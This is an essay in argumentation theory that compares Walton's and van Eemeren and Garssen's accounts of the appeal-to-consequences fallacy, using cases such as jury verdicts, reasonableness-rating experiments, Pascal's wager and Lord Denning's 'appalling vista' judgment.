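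Their view seems right, and it helps with cases that don't fit Walton's usual pattern. Suppose a group is choosing a restaurant, and one person objects that the Thai place is too far away. Another replies that it can't be more than ten minutes' walk, because otherwise they would miss their train. This is a fallacious appeal to consequences, even though the group is deliberating. Walton could say that the two have slipped into a short persuasion dialogue about the distance. Either way, the reply is bad because the inconvenience of missing the train is not evidence of how far away the restaurant is.

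Whether the Mexican War was just is also not purely a question of fact, because it is partly a moral question. Traditional just war theory asks, among other things, whether the good a war could be expected to achieve was in proportion to the harm. On that view, some consequences do bear on A, but they are the expected consequences of fighting the war, not those of questioning it long afterwards.

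The guilty verdict is the hardest case for the summary that appeals to consequences are "fine for action", because it is both a finding of fact and an act of the court. Suppose a jury is urged to convict because an acquittal would cause riots. As a recommendation to act, this argument fits the negative form of Walton's scheme exactly: an acquittal would have bad consequences, so the jury should not acquit. Someone who relied on the summary would have to accept it. The argument is fallacious because a court may convict only if the evidence proves guilt, so the jury is not free to choose the verdict with the best results. Walton and Macagno say that judging whether an argument is relevant in a trial requires some knowledge of the trial's purpose and procedural rules. Those rules can differ from one stage to the next. A judge passing sentence may often consider the danger to the public, even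 though the same danger would have been no reason to convict.

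## A stricter account, and cases that test the line between fact and action

Walton's view is, roughly, that appeals to consequences are acceptable in arguments about what to do but fallacious in arguments about what is true. Van Eemeren and Garssen hold something very close to this as a strict rule. They work in pragma-dialectics, the Amsterdam theory of argument that van Eemeren founded with Rob Grootendorst. The theory describes an ideal discussion in which two people follow ten rules to settle a disagreement on its merits, and it defines a fallacy as any move that breaks one of those rules.

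### Why no critical question could help

Rule 8 covers arguments that are not spelled out as formally valid reasoning, which means nearly all everyday arguments. Whoever defends a standpoint this way has to choose a suitable scheme and apply it correctly. The case against the appeal to consequences runs as follows:

1. A scheme is supposed to transfer acceptability from the reason to the standpoint, so that someone who accepts the reason has grounds to accept the standpoint.
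2. In an appeal to consequences, the reason is a value judgment and the standpoint is descriptive.
3. The acceptability of a descriptive standpoint never depends on how good or bad its consequences are.
4. So the reason transfers nothing to the standpoint.
5. So the scheme is unsuitable, and every use of it breaks Rule 8.

Nearly everything depends on step 3, which is Hume's point about dangerous opinions in more technical language.

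Using an unsuitable argument scheme is worse than applying a suitable one badly. *Argument schemes* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2019) lists six critical questions for pragmatic argumentation, which recommends an action because of its results. Does the action lead to the result? Must one always carry out actions with such results? Is the result desirable? Would another result be better? Does the action have unavoidable bad side effects? Could other actions achieve the same thing more easily or cheaply? The list includes the two questions missing from Walton's, about alternatives and about whether the result is really good.

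A slippery slope argument fails the question of whether the result will follow. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2005), in *Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes*, therefore class it as a wrong use of a suitable scheme. Better evidence could repair such an argument, but not the house owner's argument about the foundations. Even if the owner shows that a crack would lead to a large and very unwelcome bill, the surveyor still knows nothing more about the concrete.

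Pragma-dialecticians hold that the two parties agree on which schemes to allow before they argue, so in principle they could agree to accept appeals to consequences. Van Eemeren and Garssen rule this out by saying that some schemes are unsuitable by definition. That seems right, but it means that the objection to this scheme comes from step 3 and does not depend on what the parties agree.

### A mismatch or a shift

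Walton and the Amsterdam theorists agree about most cases. Both would let a doctor advise against salt because of its effects, and both would refuse to treat a forecast of riots as evidence of guilt. But Walton explains the fault as an illegitimate shift from one kind of dialogue to another, so a critic has to know the purpose of the conversation. Van Eemeren and Garssen explain it as a mismatch between a reason and a standpoint, which a critic can usually find by comparing two sentences. This is an advantage with short texts, and with cases like the dispute over how far away the Thai restaurant was, where the type of dialogue hardly matters.

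The mismatch is less helpful with Rescher's Mexican War example. Pragma-dialecticians recognize evaluative standpoints as well as descriptive and prescriptive ones, and "the United States had justice on its side" is at least partly evaluative. Just war theory treats some consequences as relevant to such a claim, so a critic of the argument has to explain why comfort to the enemy isn't one of them. The critic can explain this with Walton's distinction between A and A+, but not with the rule about descriptive standpoints.

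The two diagnoses can overlap. Van Eemeren and Garssen cite a 2018 interview in which the rapper Kanye West said that 400 years of slavery "sounds like a choice". Van Lathan, of the entertainment channel TMZ, answered that such statements had consequences for people still marginalized by the legacy of slavery. Van Eemeren and Garssen class this answer as an *ad consequentiam* fallacy, but they add in a footnote that Lathan did not discuss whether West was factually correct and turned to whether the remark was wise. This is very nearly Walton's diagnosis. If Lathan meant only that West should not talk like that, his standpoint was prescriptive, and by van Eemeren and Garssen's own rule he committed no fallacy.

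### How ambiguous wording hides it

An arguer can make the fallacy look even more like its legitimate counterparts by wording either the standpoint or the reason ambiguously. Van Eemeren and Garssen argue that listeners presume other people are being reasonable, so when a sentence has a sensible reading and a silly one, they choose the sensible one.

Phrases such as "cannot be seen as" and "should not be regarded as" make a standpoint ambiguous. "Cancer cannot be seen as uncontrolled cell growth" may mean that cancer is something else, or that people ought not to describe it that way. Van Eemeren and Garssen give a real example from J. Wiese, a doctor who followed an alternative cancer treatment called the Moerman method. Wiese called it careless to say that cancer is mainly uncontrollable cell growth that only doctors can stop, because this theory takes away patients' confidence that they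 can heal themselves. If Wiese meant this as advice on how to talk to patients, it is an ordinary argument from bad results. But Wiese also called the theory "untruthful", so the claim was more likely about cancer itself. Such wording also breaks Rule 10, which forbids confusingly ambiguous language.

With "absurd", which can mean either false or awful, the standpoint remains plainly factual and the ambiguity is in the reason.

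### The experiment

Van Eemeren and Garssen tested whether the first kind of disguise works. They asked 31 adults with no training in argumentation theory to read 35 short written dialogues, five of each of seven types, and rate the last remark in each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one of the open appeals, Lisa says the sun will plausibly never stop functioning, because otherwise life on earth would become impossible. In one of the disguised appeals, Sanne and Alex discuss whether men are more rational than women, and Sanne says rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because seeing it that way would unintentionally give men an advantage in job applications and promotions.

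Open appeals averaged 2.10, disguised ones 3.13 and sound pragmatic arguments 5.58. The difference of about one point between open and disguised appeals was statistically significant. Disguised appeals therefore seemed more reasonable than open ones, but their average was still below the midpoint of 4, on the unreasonable side of the scale. The low score for open appeals was consistent with the 2005 study, in which Dutch secondary-school pupils gave them 2.64, against 5.03 for sound pragmatic arguments.

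The study used a small, non-random sample of 31 volunteers, whom language students at the University of Amsterdam selected. The dialogues were invented, on subjects chosen to avoid strong feelings, but van Eemeren and Garssen think that in practice the fallacy occurs mostly in arguments about religion and discrimination. The two published examples also differ in more than their wording. Hardly anyone believes that the sun will last forever, while many people would agree with Sanne whatever reason she gave. With only five dialogues of each type, such differences could have affected the results.

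It is also unclear whether the people who gave higher ratings were deceived. Someone who took Sanne to be recommending how people should think and talk about men was rating a different and better argument. The experiment shows that ambiguous wording makes the remark seem less unreasonable, but it does not show how many people missed a fallacy.

The experiment did not cover "absurd". Van Eemeren and Garssen said they would test it next, but when they reviewed the project in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (2023), they reported a result only for the other disguise. A later paper from the project, *For your own good* by van Eemeren, Garssen and Xie (2026), is a replication about threats.

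The 2023 review gives average reasonableness ratings from earlier tests with undisguised examples. The variant that resembles *reductio ad absurdum* averaged 3.92, almost exactly neutral, and its sound counterpart only 4.39. The variant that resembles pragmatic argumentation averaged 2.96, and its sound counterpart 5.03. The 2019 paper says that ordinary people judged both variants very unreasonable, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.92. People seem to be poor at telling a false consequence from an unwelcome one, even when the examples are undisguised.

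### Predicting what someone will do

The argument "She would lose her job if she boarded that flight, so she won't board" seems sensible, even though it has exactly the form of an appeal to bad consequences and its conclusion is a factual claim about the future.

People do reason this way. Bonnefon and Hilton (2004), in *Consequential conditionals*, studied statements that an action would have a good or bad result for the person taking it. Readers inferred that the person would act if the result was good and would not act if it was bad, and the inference was stronger when the result was more extreme. A bad result could even make people less willing to accept the conclusion of a valid argument. For example, if Ann is invited, and she will buy a dress if she is invited, it follows that she will buy a dress. But people are less willing to draw such a conclusion after learning that, say, the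 dress would leave her unable to pay the rent. In *A theory of utility conditionals*, Bonnefon calls conclusions of this sort "paralogical" and traces them to people's beliefs about how others make decisions.

Bonnefon and Sloman (2013), in *The Causal Structure of Utility Conditionals*, found that readers' predictions about whether someone will act depend heavily on whether the action causes the result. In one experiment, 41 students in Toulouse read sentences such as "If he accepts this deal, then he is ruined" and rated whether he would accept, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). Some read that the deal was very bad, so accepting would ruin him. Others read that it appealed only to desperate people, so accepting would be a sign that he was already ruined. For the four sentences with bad results, the average rating was −1.7 when the action caused the result and +0.2 when it was only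 a sign of it. For good results, the averages were +3.3 and +2.1. A second experiment with more uniform wording had similar results.

We would expect this if the readers were thinking about motives, as people do when they guess how a town council with something to gain will vote. The prediction should also depend on the woman's own values, so a rival who would love to see her lose her job should make the same prediction as a friend. If her mother says "She won't board, because I would miss her terribly", that is evidence only if the daughter cares.

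Walton's account deals with this case more easily. If two colleagues are wondering whether she will board, the remark about her job addresses that question, so there is no shift. They can then ask whether she knows about the risk, or whether she has a better offer at the other end. The strict rule, applied to the sentence as spoken, would classify the remark as a fallacy.

A defender of the rule can reply that the sentence leaves out part of the reason. Van Eemeren and Garssen have a procedure for making unstated premises explicit before judging an argument, and here the full reason is that she wants to keep the job, believes she would lose it by taking the flight, and can stay at home. These are claims of fact supporting a claim of fact. This reply is convincing, but it makes the verdict depend on how a critic fills in the missing premise. The strict account was attractive because a critic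 only had to compare two sentences.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the *Pensées*, published in 1670 after his death, that reason cannot settle whether God exists but that everyone has to bet one way or the other. Someone who bets on God and is right gains an infinitely happy life, and someone who bets on God and is wrong loses little. In modern notation, let p be the probability that God exists and c the worldly cost of believing. The expected value of believing is then

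p × ∞ − c = ∞

for any p above zero, however small, while a life without belief has only a finite value. So one should believe.

The calculation does not change p, the probability that God exists. An atheist who thinks the chance is one in a million could accept every step and still think so. The wager concludes that one should believe in God, not that God exists, so it is not an appeal to consequences in the sense of a disputed inference about truth. On the strict account it is pragmatic argumentation, and the usual questions apply, such as whether believing leads to the reward. It might not if God prefers honest doubters, or if the god who exists is not the one Pascal had in mind.

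But philosophers disagree about whether benefits can be reasons for belief at all. W. K. Clifford held in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Nishi Shah defended the same side in *A New Argument for Evidentialism* (2006), arguing that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, the question immediately gives way to whether it is true, and only evidence helps to answer that. On this view, a reward for believing is at most a reason to want the belief, or to do things that might produce it. Pascal seems to have noticed the difficulty, since he advised those who could not believe to do things that people can do for a reward, such as taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came.

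William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He thought a person could choose between beliefs on the basis of hopes and needs when the choice is live, unavoidable and important, and the evidence cannot settle it. Susanna Rinard goes further in *No Exception for Belief* (2017), arguing that the rationality of a belief depends on the same kinds of considerations as the rationality of anything else, such as wearing a raincoat. None of them treats the reward as evidence that God exists.

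If Clifford and Shah are right, "you should believe that God exists" is worded as a prescription, but only evidence can support it. The strict account, which sorts arguments by whether the standpoint is prescriptive, would then fail to exclude some bad arguments. A pragma-dialectician could answer that Clifford's objection belongs under a further critical question, whether one must always do what leads to a good result.

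Walton's account better separates fair from unfair uses of the wager. Pascal says openly that reason cannot settle the matter and then proposes a different question. This comes close to meeting Wells and Reed's conditions, which require a person to ask before leaving a persuasion dialogue. A preacher who has been insisting that God exists, and turns to the wager only when asked for evidence, has changed the subject without asking, though the words may be the same as Pascal's. A defender of the strict account could point to Rule 2, which forbids people who advance a standpoint from refusing to defend it when asked. The preacher does break that rule, but a critic who applies it also has to look back at what the preacher was asked.

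One of van Eemeren and Garssen's own examples shows why this is necessary. In a discussion with the biologist Richard Dawkins, the conservative Christian campaigner Wendy Wright said that people who believe a loving creator made them are more likely to treat others with respect. Van Eemeren and Garssen take her conclusion to be that such a creator exists. They are probably right, since Wright was defending creationism, but the words they quote would equally support the conclusion that people should believe in such a creator.

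### Lord Denning's "appalling vista"

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The following year, a jury convicted six men of the murders, largely on confessions that the men said the police had obtained by violence and threats. The trial judge had heard eight days of evidence on these claims and believed the police. The six men later sued the police for assault, and the case reached the Court of Appeal on the police's appeal. In *Hunter and Others v Chief Constable of West Midlands* (1980), Lord Denning, the senior judge, said that without the confessions there was not enough evidence even to charge the men. A victory in the lawsuit would therefore undermine the convictions.

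The court stopped the lawsuit before it came to trial. Green (2023), in *Beware of judges employing rhetoric*, quotes Denning's reasoning. If the men lost, many people would have spent time and money for nothing. If they won, it would mean that the police were guilty of perjury and violence and that the convictions were wrong. Denning called this "such an appalling vista" that every sensible person would say, "It cannot be right that these actions should go any further."

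Denning's stated conclusion was that "the actions should be stopped", which is a decision about a lawsuit. Some readers have taken his argument as a finding about the police. A case digest, *McIlkenny v Chief Constable of the West Midlands*, reports that the court stopped the case because the allegations were too serious to be believed, which would be a textbook appeal to consequences. Denning also gave other grounds, including that the trial judge had already decided the question and the jury had presumably agreed. When the case reached the House of Lords, in *Hunter v Chief Constable of the West Midlands Police and Others* (1981), Lord Diplock said the only question was whether to strike out the claim against the police. Without repeating the argument about the vista, he upheld the result on the ground that a civil lawsuit is not a proper way to attack a final criminal verdict, unless new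 evidence entirely changes the case.

The strict account handles this case better because it takes the conclusion as stated and then supplies questions that show how weak the argument is. One question is whether letting the lawsuit continue would lead to the bad results. A pardon or a new appeal might well follow if the men won, but perjury and violence would not. If the police had beaten the men, they had done so in 1974, and stopping a lawsuit in 1980 could only keep people from finding out. In Bonnefon and Sloman's terms, a victory would be a sign of the violence, not its cause. Another question is whether stopping the lawsuit had bad side effects. It might leave six innocent men in prison, which Denning does not weigh against the cost of a trial in this passage.

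The stated argument may still rest on a fallacy. The vista is a reason to stop the lawsuit only if it makes the men's story harder to believe, but how appalling a story is has no bearing on whether it is true. The phrase "it cannot be right" helps to obscure this because it is so close to "it cannot be true", and "cannot be seen as" has a similar effect.

A defender of Walton could say that a theory of shifts is meant for cases like this. The men claimed that the police had beaten them, and Denning answered with reasons for not discussing it, so the court did not test the police's denial any further. The parallel with the Mexican War is close. But courts have rules about when to reopen a question, and Diplock relied on one, so the move from "did it happen?" to "should we hear this case?" was not illegitimate in itself. Denning, however, gave a bad reason for applying that rule.

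On 14 March 1991 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, as the Home Secretary told Parliament that afternoon (Hansard 1991). According to the CCRC, a public body created as a result of the case, the court had found them unsafe and unsatisfactory. Denning later said that the police had "let us all down" (The Irish Times, *`Appalling vista' observation stuck*). The quashing shows how much harm the 1980 argument left out, since the six men had spent another eleven years in prison. It does not by itself prove that the argument was bad, because a judge can reason well and still reach a result that later evidence overturns.
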